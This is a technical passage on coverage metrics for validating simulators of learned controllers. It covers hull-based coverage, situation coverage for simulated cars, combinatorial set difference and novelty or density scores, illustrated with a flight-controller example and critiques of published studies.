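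Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used an image-recognition network to describe each picture with 512 numbers, then picked some of these numbers at random. The hull of a million training images contained 90% of the test images when they used 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Networks of this kind perform well on such images anyway, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

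An aircraft's speed, attitude and angular rates depend on one another, and its flights fill only a small part of the space, but this does not by itself solve the problem. Balestriero and colleagues also drew data from a single curve that wound through many dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes part of this. He compressed the activity in a network's last hidden layer into a few dimensions and found that most test samples then lay inside the hull of the training samples. But he too found that being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion.

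Engineers can check whether the hull is still informative by holding back some validation points and counting how many lie outside the hull of the rest. If 95% of them do, finding 95% of the policy's states outside the hull is little evidence of poor coverage.

The volume ratio also falls sharply as the number of variables grows. In Egeberg's simulations with 100 tests, the hull covered 2.5% of the domain with eight variables and 0.3% with ten. With eight or more variables, Egeberg treated the whole domain as outside the hull when calculating the new measure, so the measure no longer distinguished the inside of the hull from the outside.

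### How to scale the variables and which to keep

Distances remain easy to calculate in many dimensions, but they depend on the units. Suppose the flight controller visits a state with an angle of attack of 10 degrees and an airspeed of 70 metres per second. One validation point has the same speed but an angle of 4 degrees, and another has the same angle but a speed of 80 metres per second. In these units, the first point is nearer, with a distance of 6 compared with 10. If engineers divide each variable by its range, say 16 degrees and 80 metres per second, the distances become 0.375 and 0.125, and the second point is nearer. Near the stall, the second point is probably the better guide to the simulator's error.

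Switching an axis to a logarithmic scale can change which points are inside a hull and what share of the domain the hull covers, though stretching the axis changes neither. Hemez and colleagues plotted strain rate on a logarithmic scale, which puts test 10 inside the hull. On a linear scale, test 10 would be far outside and would raise coverage by about 13 percentage points, while tests 11 and 12 together would add less than a tenth of a point.

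Atamturktur and colleagues first rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1, then stretch it according to how strongly it affects the model's output, so gaps in influential variables count for more. But the sensitivities come from the model being tested. If the model wrongly omits a variable's effect, that variable gets a low weight, and gaps in the data along it barely reduce the measured coverage.

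Leaving out a variable can only make coverage look better. Without rescaling, it never increases the distance between two points or moves a state from inside the hull to outside. Keeping every variable also has a drawback. In a walking robot's state of 45 numbers, differences in unimportant variables can outweigh differences in the ones that affect the error.

Cowling's ball positions did not include information about the lighting, which was dimmer during the robot's runs than in the demonstrations. In a separate trial under brighter light, the policy that usually failed to move did so successfully in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same trained versions in dim light.

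## Counting situations: tests of a simulated car

Distances between states depend on how engineers scale the variables, and some conditions, such as the shape of a road junction or the presence of a cyclist, have no natural distance. Engineers can instead divide the possible situations into cells and count how many cells contain a test. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed this measure for autonomous robots, including self-driving cars, and *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applied it to an aerial drone in a mine.

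The idea comes from software testing. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run, and requirements coverage is the share of the requirements that tests have checked. Both can reach 100% while the tests miss something important about the outside world. Suppose a delivery robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy roads, and engineers test it on all three. If nobody thought of snow, no line of code or requirement covers it, so neither measure shows a gap. Situation coverage starts from a list of situations the robot could meet. Alexander and colleagues expect that testers who draw up such a list are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes.

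Their worked example is a self-driving car at road junctions. Roads can leave a junction in up to four directions, and at least one must exist, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible shapes. The car can meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. Requiring each kind of road user at each shape gives 15 × 4 = 60 cells, and situation coverage is the share of these cells that the tests fill. Requiring the shapes and the road users separately would give only 15 + 4 = 19 cells, but the tests might then never include a lorry at a crossroads.

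A car can drive on a map that has a crossroads and a lorry without meeting the lorry at the crossroads. Alexander and colleagues therefore prefer to score a test after the run, and to fill the cell for that combination only if the car met the lorry there.

Every division into cells relies on the assumption that the robot behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, throughout a cell. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis, and it may not hold for the 60 cells. A car might misjudge a turning lorry only when the two approach from particular directions, and a test could fill the cell without including those directions. Alexander and colleagues suggest filling each cell about ten times with different runs and advise against relying on situation coverage alone.

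### Faults planted in a simulated car

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, examined whether filling more cells helps testers find more faults. Their simulated car had to reach a target on a small road network without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They described each map by three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the previous junction, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Six levels of each distance gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

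The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. It filled about 170 cells, or 80%. A purely random method with the same computing time ran 218 maps and filled about 78 cells, or 36%. Hawkins and Alexander ran every map once with each of seven planted faults, such as halving the distance at which the car looks for road markings.

Both methods found all seven faults. The average map revealed 5.05 of them with coverage guidance and 4.50 with the random method, but the random method ran more maps and so had more detections, roughly 980 in total compared with 860. The largest differences were for two faults that appear only during overtaking. The share of runs that revealed these was 16 percentage points higher with coverage guidance, probably because its maps had longer routes and gave the car more chances to overtake.

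In another experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied the coverage from 38% to 68%. The differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault. The faults may have been too easy to detect for higher coverage to show an advantage. The car had accidents in about a third of runs even without a planted fault, so Hawkins and Alexander used only the seven of their 20 faults that stood out clearly from this background.

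### SitCov and a T-junction

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a larger test system, SitCov, in the driving simulator CARLA. The test car approaches a T-junction, and another vehicle crosses its path in one of 12 ways. Eight other factors, each with six levels, describe the weather and the road, including fog density and road friction. The combinations form 12 × 6⁸ cells, or about 20 million. A batch of 20 runs took almost half an hour, so one run per cell would take more than 50 years on the same computer.

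SitCov instead keeps a separate count for each factor and is more likely to choose the less-used levels for the next run. In 100 runs, each way of crossing comes up about eight times and each level of fog about 17 times, but many combinations never occur.

The car used a neural network to recognise the other vehicle in camera images, and braked if that vehicle looked close. Tahir and Alexander planted three faults in the detection settings and counted crashes in 100 runs of each kind.

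| Planted fault | Crashes, coverage-guided | Crashes, random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Car ignores detections below 95% confidence | 58 | 69 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles near the image centre | 51 | 54 |
| Car brakes only when the vehicle is extremely close | 37 | 40 |

They attributed any crashes above 30 to the fault. By this measure, the random method triggered all three faults more often than the other method did (39, 24 and 10 times, compared with 28, 21 and 7). Even the largest gap, 69 total crashes against 58, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the runs were independent.

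Tahir and Alexander argue that coverage guidance still gives more trustworthy failure rates for each situation. The random method tested some crossings so rarely that their measured crash rate was 100%. But eight runs per crossing is also a small sample. If the true crash rate is 30%, an estimate from eight runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) repeated the comparison with milder faults, expecting coverage guidance to do better when faults were harder to find. For example, they set the confidence threshold at 80%, closer to the normal 70%. The random method did better again. With the milder braking fault, the coverage-guided runs had only 27 failures, fewer than Tahir and Alexander's runs had with no fault at all, so chance may have mattered as much as the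 fault.

Covering many situations can also conflict with other aims. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared simulated pedestrians with different decision rules. When there were few pedestrians, the more sophisticated rules produced more near-collisions, which the tests were meant to produce, but lower situation coverage, because each test stopped as soon as a near-collision occurred.

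### Counting real measurements in the same cells

These studies count tests of a simulated vehicle and assume that the simulator is accurate. Lesage and Alexander, who study robots that work beside people, point out that a safety case must also show that the simulated environment is representative. To show this, engineers can keep the same cells but count validation points instead of simulated tests. A cell is then covered only if it contains enough real measurements to compare with the simulator.

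The flight controller's four regions can serve as cells. Three of them have validation data, so plain coverage is 75%. Like the hull ratio, this ignores how often the policy visits each region. Weighting by visits corrects this:

visit-weighted coverage = sum over cells of (policy's visit share) × (1 if the cell has at least m validation points, otherwise 0)

With m = 1, coverage is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 90%. The ten points near the stall are enough to count 40% of the policy's time as covered. If a region needs at least 30 points, only level flight and turns qualify, and coverage falls to 50%.

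| Minimum points per region | Regions that qualify | Share of regions | Share of the policy's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | Level flight, turns, near stall | 75% | 90% |
| 11 to 50 | Level flight, turns | 50% | 50% |
| 51 to 140 | Level flight | 25% | 20% |

Raising the minimum from 10 to 11 lowers visit-weighted coverage by 40 percentage points, so the engineers should choose it before they see the counts. They could base it on how often they would accept a large error. If none of n independent measurements in a region exceeds some tolerance, the true share of errors above it could still be as high as

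1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. This is 26% for ten points, about 10% for 30 and 5% for 59, provided that the measurements are a fair sample of the states the policy visits in the region.

Measurements from the same manoeuvre are not independent. An instrument that records 50 times a second produces 500 points in ten seconds, all from one approach to the stall. It is safer to count separate manoeuvres, and the count should include only those that reached the region. If a pilot planned a near-stall test but recovered early, the flight does not count towards the near-stall cell.

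An error in the simulated visit shares changes the score. With m = 1, coverage is 1 minus the post-stall share. If the real aircraft spent 30% of its time past the stall instead of 10%, coverage would be 70% instead of 90%.

### A database of motorway driving

Engineers who test self-driving cars also collect recordings of real traffic and need to know what the recordings cover. For this purpose, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, proposed a measure with partial credit. They sort recordings into categories, such as another car cutting in, and attach tags that describe details, such as a truck nearby. If N is the number of recordings in a category with a given tag, then

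coverage(n) = average over all pairs of category and tag of min(n, N)/n

A pair with at least n recordings gets full credit, and one with half as many gets half.

They applied this to HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. It contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving, from which they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The ten categories and 18 tags made 180 pairs, and each pair had at least ten recordings, so coverage(10) was 100%. None of the tags described weather or lighting, so this score doesn't measure coverage of rain or darkness.

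The published counts give a coverage(100) of about 97%, but nine pairs have fewer than 100 recordings, and one has only 12. Eight of the nine are in the two categories where the car itself changes lanes. A driving policy that changes lanes often would therefore depend heavily on the part of the data with the fewest recordings, which the 97% average does not show.

For the flight controller, with n = 30, the near-stall region gets a third of full credit for its ten points. The average over regions is 58%, and weighting by visits gives 63%. Partial credit avoids the sudden drop between 10 and 11 points, but a score of 63% could also mean that every region has 19 of the 30 points needed for full credit, so the engineers would also have to report the count for each region.

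De Gelder and colleagues also measured the share of recorded time that belonged to at least one category, which can reveal missing categories. The share was about 75%. In the rest of the time, no other vehicle was doing anything on their list, and adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would bring the share to 100%. Engineers could similarly check how much of a policy's time falls outside all their cells. But de Gelder and colleagues warn that very broad categories, such as driving on a motorway, easily reach 100% and can still miss important details.

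### Cells based on physical failures

Engineers can raise the coverage score with the same ten data points by redrawing the regions. Splitting level flight into five smaller regions, each with some data, would raise plain coverage from 75% to 88% (seven of eight regions). Visit-weighted coverage would stay at 90%, because the five new regions would have the same total visits as the old one. But merging the near-stall and post-stall regions would raise both scores to 100%.

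Deriving the cells from the ways a system can physically fail can make the choice less arbitrary. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) did this in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* for a learned controller that performs J-turns, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. They listed four failures: turning too little or too much, exceeding the tyres' grip, spinning too fast, and rolling too far. For each failure, they identified conditions that make it more likely and used these as factors.

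The factors were four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds at which steering begins, and three headings at which counter-steering begins. To check the test setup, Chandra Shekar and colleagues added two factors that should have had no effect: day or night, and three lengths of driving after the turn. This gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 cells, and they ran each once in CARLA.

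The controller's reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from one starting condition. In the new trials, 195 of 1,152 (16.9%) were acceptable, meaning the car turned to within 10 degrees of the target and was no longer spinning or sliding at the end. The waiting time had the strongest effect. No trial succeeded when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. The two check factors made almost no difference. For example, 16.8% of trials were acceptable by day and 17.0% at night.

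The 16.9% figure weights every cell equally, so it does not estimate how often the controller would succeed in use. Leaving out the trials with the shortest wait would raise it to 195 of 864, or 22.6%. Estimating the success rate in use would require knowing the share of J-turns that drivers or a planning system would start in each cell.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also performed two J-turns with a real car. Their simulated trials tested the controller in all 1,152 cells, but the two real runs could test the simulator in at most two cells, or less than 0.2%. In both runs the car reversed at about 6 metres per second, a low speed at which the simulator predicted that the turn could succeed.

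The real car turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the average of 181.6 in the accepted simulations. But peak sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times as high in simulation, while the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much. The simulated cars were moving faster, which could explain some of the extra acceleration but not the smaller roll, because in a real car more sideways acceleration causes more roll. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. They measured the success rates at higher speeds in this simulator, which they had not compared with the real car at those speeds.

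### Too many cells and uneven errors

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried a search that ran only some of the 1,152 cells. It started from extreme combinations of the factors and then looked for the boundary between success and failure. After 631 trials, it had tested every level of every factor, so it scored perfectly on an index that counts levels. But it had missed 14 of the 195 successes, all in two small groups at high reverse speeds. Four well-chosen trials would also have earned a perfect score, because no factor had more than four levels. Counting combinations of two or more factors is a stricter test, and it still avoids counting every full combination.

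Engineers can shorten the list by counting only the cells the policy visits. In 10,000 recorded steps, a policy can visit at most 10,000 of SitCov's 20 million cells, and the others have no weight in the visit-weighted score. Real measurements are still scarce, since 200 validation points can fill at most 200 cells. Engineers can also drop factors that have no effect on the error. Without its two check factors, the J-turn study would have had 192 cells. But those trials involved no cameras, and day or night could matter a great deal to a car that steers by camera images.

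Larger cells are more likely to contain unequal errors. In the J-turn study, the controller succeeded in 22.6% of trials in rain but only 4.9% in fog, although the simulated road was less slippery in fog. The cell's label did not include the car's initial speed. In the fog trials, the cars were already rolling slowly when the manoeuvre began, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues could not tell whether fog or initial speed caused the failures.

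The flight controller's near-stall cell could have a similar problem. Suppose five of its ten points lie between 9 and 10 degrees angle of attack, with an average error of 3, and the other five lie between 10 and 11 degrees, with an average error of 9. The cell's average is 6, but a policy that flies mostly at 11.5 degrees would probably have errors above 9. Splitting the cell at 10 degrees would show the difference, but each half would then have only five points.

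## Counting combinations of conditions: aircraft images from two parts of California

SitCov, the test system for a simulated T-junction, has nine factors, which form about 20 million full combinations but only 1,584 pairs of values, such as dense fog with a slippery road. Each run contains 36 of these pairs. Testing every pair would take far fewer than 20 million runs, but at least 72, because each of the 12 ways of crossing has to occur with each of the six levels of fog.

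Software testers call this way of counting combinatorial coverage. They choose a number t, list every combination of values that any t factors can take, and calculate the share that occurs in their tests:

t-way coverage = (number of t-way value combinations in the data) / (number of possible t-way value combinations)

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example of four tests for a program with four inputs.

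| Input | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every input takes both of its values, so coverage is 100% for t = 1. For t = 2, there are six pairs of inputs with four settings each, or 24 combinations. The tests contain 19 of them, so coverage is 79%. One of the five missing combinations is a = 1 and b = 1.

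Testers usually keep t small because most known software failures depend on few factors. Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, describes 15 years of data on recalled medical devices. A single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. In several other kinds of software, no failure involved more than six factors. Even large test sets can miss many combinations of that size. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* describes a spacecraft control program with 82 variables, whose 7,489 tests contained 94% of the possible pairs but only 54% of the five-way combinations.

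Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, adapted the idea to compare two datasets. The source is usually the data that trained a model, and the target is the data the model will meet in use. Their measure is

set difference = (number of t-way combinations in the target but not in the source) / (number of t-way combinations in the target)

The formula gives 0 if the source contains every combination in the target and 1 if it contains none. Swapping source and target usually changes the result. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems suggests comparing feature interactions, and this formula is one way to do that.

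### Training in the south, testing in the north

Lanus and colleagues applied the measure to a public collection of 32,000 small satellite images, a quarter of which show an aeroplane. They split the images into two sets, one from southern California and one from northern California. The southern set was about twice as large. A model trained to recognise aeroplanes in the northern images lost no accuracy on the southern ones, but a model trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones.

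*ATTL*, a follow-up by Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues including Lanus and Freeman, lists the 12 features, which were the mean and variance of each image's red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance values. The researchers divided each feature's range into three equal bins and paired each bin with each of the two labels, "plane" and "no plane", giving 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

| | Southern images | Northern images |
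| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (0.02) | 8 of 67 (0.12) |

In Ahamed and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on southern images was right on about 98% of other southern images and 92.19% of northern ones. The set difference was larger for the transfer from south to north (0.12) than from north to south (0.02), which matched the loss of accuracy. Based on the number of images, one would have expected the opposite.

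Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues say in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the measure could have predicted this result. But a measure unrelated to accuracy would have had an even chance of being larger in the direction where accuracy fell. The case shows that a bigger dataset can have worse coverage and that coverage can differ by direction. It can't show how much accuracy a model loses for a given set difference, or whether the missing pairs caused the loss. Kuhn also said in a 2024 talk that much more work is needed to understand the link between combination differences and accuracy.

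Judging by Ahamed and colleagues' numbers, the missing pairs were probably not the main cause. At 98% accuracy, the network would have made about 217 errors on the northern images, but it made about 847. Fewer than 100 northern images contained a missing pair, so even if the network got all of them wrong, they would account for less than a sixth of the 630 extra errors. The missing pairs may still have reflected a wider difference between the regions, such as combinations of several features that were missing or rare in the south.

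Ahamed and colleagues then used larger combinations to choose northern images to add to the training data. Using combinations of the label and three features (t = 4), they found 395 northern images containing a combination absent from the south. Adding them raised average accuracy to 96.47%, compared with 94.90% after adding 395 random northern images. Using the label and two features, they found 150 images, and the advantage over random choice was only 0.1 percentage points.

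Ahamed and colleagues tested each network on the northern images they had not added, so the test sets differed. Choosing images with missing combinations removed those images from the test set, while choosing at random left most of them in. The gap between 96.47% and 94.90% is about 160 errors. If the network trained with random images got nearly half of the other 395 wrong, the difference in test sets would explain the whole gap. They acknowledge the problem and suggest leaving some images with missing combinations in the test set.

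### Validation data as source, policy states as target

Engineers can apply the measure to a simulator by using the validation data as the source and the policy's states as the target. For example, they could describe the flight controller's states by airspeed, angle of attack and wind, each with two values.

| Data | Airspeed | Angle of attack | Wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | Slow | Low | Calm |
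| Validation | Fast | High | Calm |
| Validation | Fast | Low | Gusty |
| Policy | Slow | High | Gusty |
| Policy | Fast | Low | Calm |

Every value in the policy's rows also appears in the validation rows, so checking one variable at a time would find no gap. The policy's rows contain six pairs of values. The validation data include fast with low, fast with calm, and low with calm, but not slow with high, slow with gusty, or high with gusty. The set difference is 3/6 = 0.5.

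The validation data contain nine of the 12 possible pairs, so ordinary two-way coverage is 75%. The three missing pairs are the ones in the policy's slow, high and gusty state.

Slow flight, a high angle of attack and a gust can together cause a stall that would not occur if any one of them were absent. An upward gust of 5 metres per second raises the angle of attack by about 4 degrees at an airspeed of 70 metres per second, but by only about 2 degrees at 140. If the wing stalls at 12 degrees and the aircraft is flying at 9, the gust causes a stall only at the lower speed. At an initial angle of 4 degrees, it causes no stall at either speed. A simulator could be accurate in all three validation rows and still be wrong about what happens when these conditions occur together.

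Neither the set difference nor the plain share of cells covered reflects how much time the policy spends in each state. Engineers could also report the share of time the policy spends in states with at least one missing pair.

### Impossible and unseen combinations

Critics of earlier uses of combinatorial coverage in machine learning objected that most possible combinations never occur naturally. Low coverage may then mean only that the data lack impossible cases. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, gives a related count of pairs of classes and visual concepts. In CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, 53.9% of these pairs never occur in training. Some may be absent because no bird of that species has the feature.

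Cody and Freeman (2023) point out in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* that the set difference avoids this problem by counting only combinations that occur in the target data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) had already answered the critics in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* by testing a classifier on modified images of handwritten digits. Lanus and Freeman report in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the classifier did worse on images with combinations missing from the training data.

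This answer is weaker for a policy that has flown only in simulation, because the simulated flights may leave out combinations that the real aircraft will meet. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe a similar gap in simulations of a small autonomous vehicle. The simulations might include snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but never snow under sunny skies. The set difference omits any combination missing from both datasets, even if the vehicle may meet it in use. Engineers therefore need a separate list of combinations they know are possible.

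### One occurrence or many

The set difference counts a combination as covered if it occurs at least once. This makes sense for ordinary software, where a faulty combination usually causes the same failure every time. In *Combination Frequency Differencing* (2021), Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker argue that it also makes sense when a model moves to new data, because testers don't need to repeat a combination once they have shown that the model handles it correctly. Ahamed and colleagues disagree, noting that one example is rarely enough for statistical learning.

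One measurement per combination is also too few to validate a simulator. Even if its error is within tolerance, up to 95% of errors for that combination could still exceed the tolerance, according to the formula used earlier to choose a minimum number of points per region.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker developed frequency differencing for other purposes, including classifying objects and analyzing security hardware. It compares how often a combination occurs in each of two datasets. If a pair occurs in 40 of 100 rows in the first dataset and 60 of 120 in the second, the difference is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. They call a combination distinguishing for a dataset if it is more than T times as frequent there as in the other, where the user chooses T.

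For the flight controller, engineers can start with a single factor, the region. The near-stall region accounts for 40% of the policy's time and 5% of the validation data, a ratio of 8. The ratio is 1.2 for turns and about 0.3 for level flight. Near-stall and post-stall flight are both distinguishing for the policy at a threshold of T = 4, but only post-stall flight is at T = 10, because it has no validation data. The same calculation works for pairs of conditions, though engineers still have to choose the threshold by judgement. They also need the counts behind the frequencies, since a 5% share could mean ten measurements or 10,000.

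Later work has not produced a simple rule for how often a combination should occur. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports pilot experiments in which several standard learning methods were trained on data where some combinations were much more frequent than others. This imbalance sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding data did not always remove its effects. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) examines how the distinguishing combinations in the training and validation data may affect a classifier. It also uses these combinations to choose which features to keep, with results comparable to those of principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing the number of variables.

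### Choosing the features, the bins and t

An irrelevant feature can change the score a lot. Suppose the engineers in the flight example add time of day as a feature, although it has no effect on the simulator's error. All the validation flights took place by day. If the policy's flights also take place by day, the validation data covers all six new pairs in the target, and the set difference falls from 0.5 to 3/12 = 0.25. If the policy's flights take place at night, the validation data covers none of the six, and the set difference rises to 9/12 = 0.75.

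Lanus and Freeman warn that including unimportant features or leaving out important ones can give misleading results. To find the important ones, they describe removing one combination from the training data, training a new model, and comparing its performance on test examples with and without that combination. For a classifier that detected aircraft in satellite images, the hour of day affected both the share of its detections that were correct and the share of aircraft it found. The season affected only the share it found, and the maximum viewing angle affected neither. Engineers could do the same with a simulator fitted to data by refitting it without a combination. For a simulator built from physical equations, they would have to compare its errors across the conditions they have measured.

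Measured coverage also depends on the choice of bins, as it does when testers choose cells by hand. More bins usually leave more combinations uncovered, while wide bins can group states with very different errors.

In the flight example, the set difference is 0 for t = 1, 0.5 for t = 2 and 1 for t = 3. Each pair of values in the policy's fast, low and calm state occurs in the validation data, but all three never occur together. For software, the failure records give some reason to stop at a small t, but they do not show how many conditions have to occur together before a flight simulator becomes inaccurate.

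Cody and Freeman tested how results vary across six datasets, including wine, rice and breast-cancer data, with t = 2, 3 and 4. They divided continuous features into five bins and compared the combinations in correctly and incorrectly classified test points with those in the training data. They also tried first transforming the features with metric learning, which moves examples of different classes further apart. The best transformation gave a larger difference between correct and incorrect points in 10 of 18 cases, no significant change in five and a smaller difference in three, all in the rice data.

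However, Cody and Freeman calculated the share of training combinations that were missing from each group of test points, because this share had correlated better with error than the reverse. It depends on the size of the group. If a classifier gets 90 test points right and ten wrong, the ten will usually lack more of the training combinations than the 90, even if the errors are random. Their method does not equalise the group sizes, so some of the difference they found may come from size. The difference also grew with accuracy, as it would if size were the cause.

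### From classifiers to simulators

These experiments tested classifiers, and none measured simulator error or the performance of a control policy. A classifier learns from the source data, so a missing combination may be one it never learned to handle. A simulator does not learn from its validation data, so it can be accurate for a missing combination if its equations are right. The set difference therefore gives the share of the policy's combinations for which nobody has checked the simulator, which may be very different from the share for which the simulator is wrong.

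Engineers could test whether the measure also predicts simulator error by holding back one validation flight at a time. For each flight, they would list the pairs of conditions found in no other flight, then compare the simulator's error in states with and without those pairs. They should hold back whole flights because neighbouring measurements from one flight usually contain the same pairs. If the errors were clearly larger in states with those pairs, the engineers would have some reason to expect the same in the states the policy visits.

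Such a test should also account for how the aircraft reached each state. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker note that combination counts do not cover sequences of inputs. An aircraft that pitches up quickly can have different airflow over its wings from one that reaches the same angle slowly, so the simulator's error may differ even though every value in the row is the same. Engineers can add pitch rate as a factor, but this adds more combinations to cover.

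## Novelty and density scores: a learned simulator of a walking robot

Combination counts depend on bins, so a state just past the edge of a bin counts the same as one far beyond it. A novelty score measures how unlike the validation data a state is with a single number, without using bins. Engineers can calculate it for every state in a policy's simulated runs and report the share of time the policy spends above some threshold. To score a state and action together, they add the command to the numbers that describe the state and put them all on comparable scales.

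### Five ways to score a state

Kernel density estimation places a small bell-shaped curve over every validation point and adds the curves up. For one variable x and n validation points x₁ to xₙ,

density(x) = (1/n) × sum over i of exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²) / (h√(2π))

A low density means a novel state. The bandwidth h sets the width of the curves, and the method assumes that one width suits all parts of the data. If h is small, the closest point contributes almost the whole sum. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this fact to connect kernel density to nearest-neighbour distance.

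Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the average of the data, taking into account the spread of each variable and the correlations between them. For two variables, let z₁ and z₂ be the distances from their averages in standard deviations, and ρ their correlation. Then

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

An aircraft in steady flight needs a higher angle of attack when it flies slowly, so the correlation between speed and angle might be −0.9. A state with speed one standard deviation above average and angle one below has D = 1.0. If speed and angle are both one standard deviation above average, D is 4.5. Both states have the same ordinary distance from the average, 1.4. The method assumes the data form a single oval cloud. For data with several clusters, *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots in shops, fits several clouds and uses the distance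 to the nearest one.

A third score is the distance r to the k-th nearest validation point. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) gives the formula that turns it into a density:

density = k / (n × c × r^d)

Here d is the number of variables, and c × r^d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r. The formula assumes the density is roughly constant inside the ball. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to stray measurements, but it can hide a small group of real ones. With k = 20, the flight controller's ten near-stall points could never make a near-stall state score as familiar, because at least ten of the state's 20 nearest neighbours would come from other regions.

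These scores can disagree even with one variable. The table uses the earlier example with validation points at angles of attack of 2, 4, 6 and 12 degrees.

| Score | 9° | 13° | 18° | Most familiar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density, h = 1° | 0.002 | 0.060 | almost 0 | 13° |
| Kernel density, h = 3° | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 9° |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9° |
| Distance to second neighbour | 3° | 7° | 12° | 9° |

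Changing the bandwidth from 1 to 3 degrees reverses the ranking of 9 and 13 degrees. Mahalanobis distance scores 9 degrees as familiar because it is close to the average of 6, and does not account for the gap between 6 and 12.

Random network distillation uses two neural networks. Engineers give the first one random weights and never train it, so it turns each state into a list of numbers with no physical meaning. They train the second, called the predictor, to reproduce those numbers for the validation data. The predictor's error on a state is the novelty score, which is usually small near states it has trained on and larger elsewhere. The method works only if the predictor does not learn to match the first network everywhere. *FARM* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, tests a version that trains one predictor on successful runs and another on failed runs and subtracts their scores.

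Engineers can also train several models on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions differ. With M models f₁ to f_M and average prediction f̄,

disagreement(s,a) = √((1/M) × sum over m of (f_m(s,a) − f̄(s,a))²)

This score assumes that the models agree where they had enough data and disagree elsewhere. *UNIQ* (2026) describes this as the usual pattern but notes that the size of the disagreement depends on the task. Models can also agree and all be wrong. For example, five flight models that leave out the wind will give similar predictions in a gust. A simulator built from physical equations makes only one prediction, so to use this score, engineers would have to fit a separate ensemble to the measurements.

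### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, engineers can hold back some validation points, score them against the rest and sort the scores. Suppose they hold back 40 points and accept false alarms for 5% of new points from the same source. Since (40 + 1) × 0.95 = 38.95, they use the 39th smallest score as the threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, they need to hold back at least 99 points.

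*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets a threshold for the k-th neighbour distance in a similar way, but uses the reference data themselves to set it. Using held-out points is safer for scores that involve training, because a network usually has smaller errors on its own training data.

The calculation assumes that the held-back points and the new ones are interchangeable, so engineers should again hold back whole flights. The 5% flag rate is also an average over all the data. Only 5% of the flight controller's validation points are near the stall, so a threshold with the right overall rate could flag all of those points and no others.

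The threshold controls only false alarms. It gives no upper limit on the share of badly simulated states that score below it, because the calculation never uses the simulator's error.

### Density in many dimensions

The formula for the k-th neighbour density contains r^d, so small changes in distance have a large effect when there are many variables. A 10% increase in r divides the density by 1.21 with two variables and by about 73 with 45, the number in the state of the walking robot discussed below.

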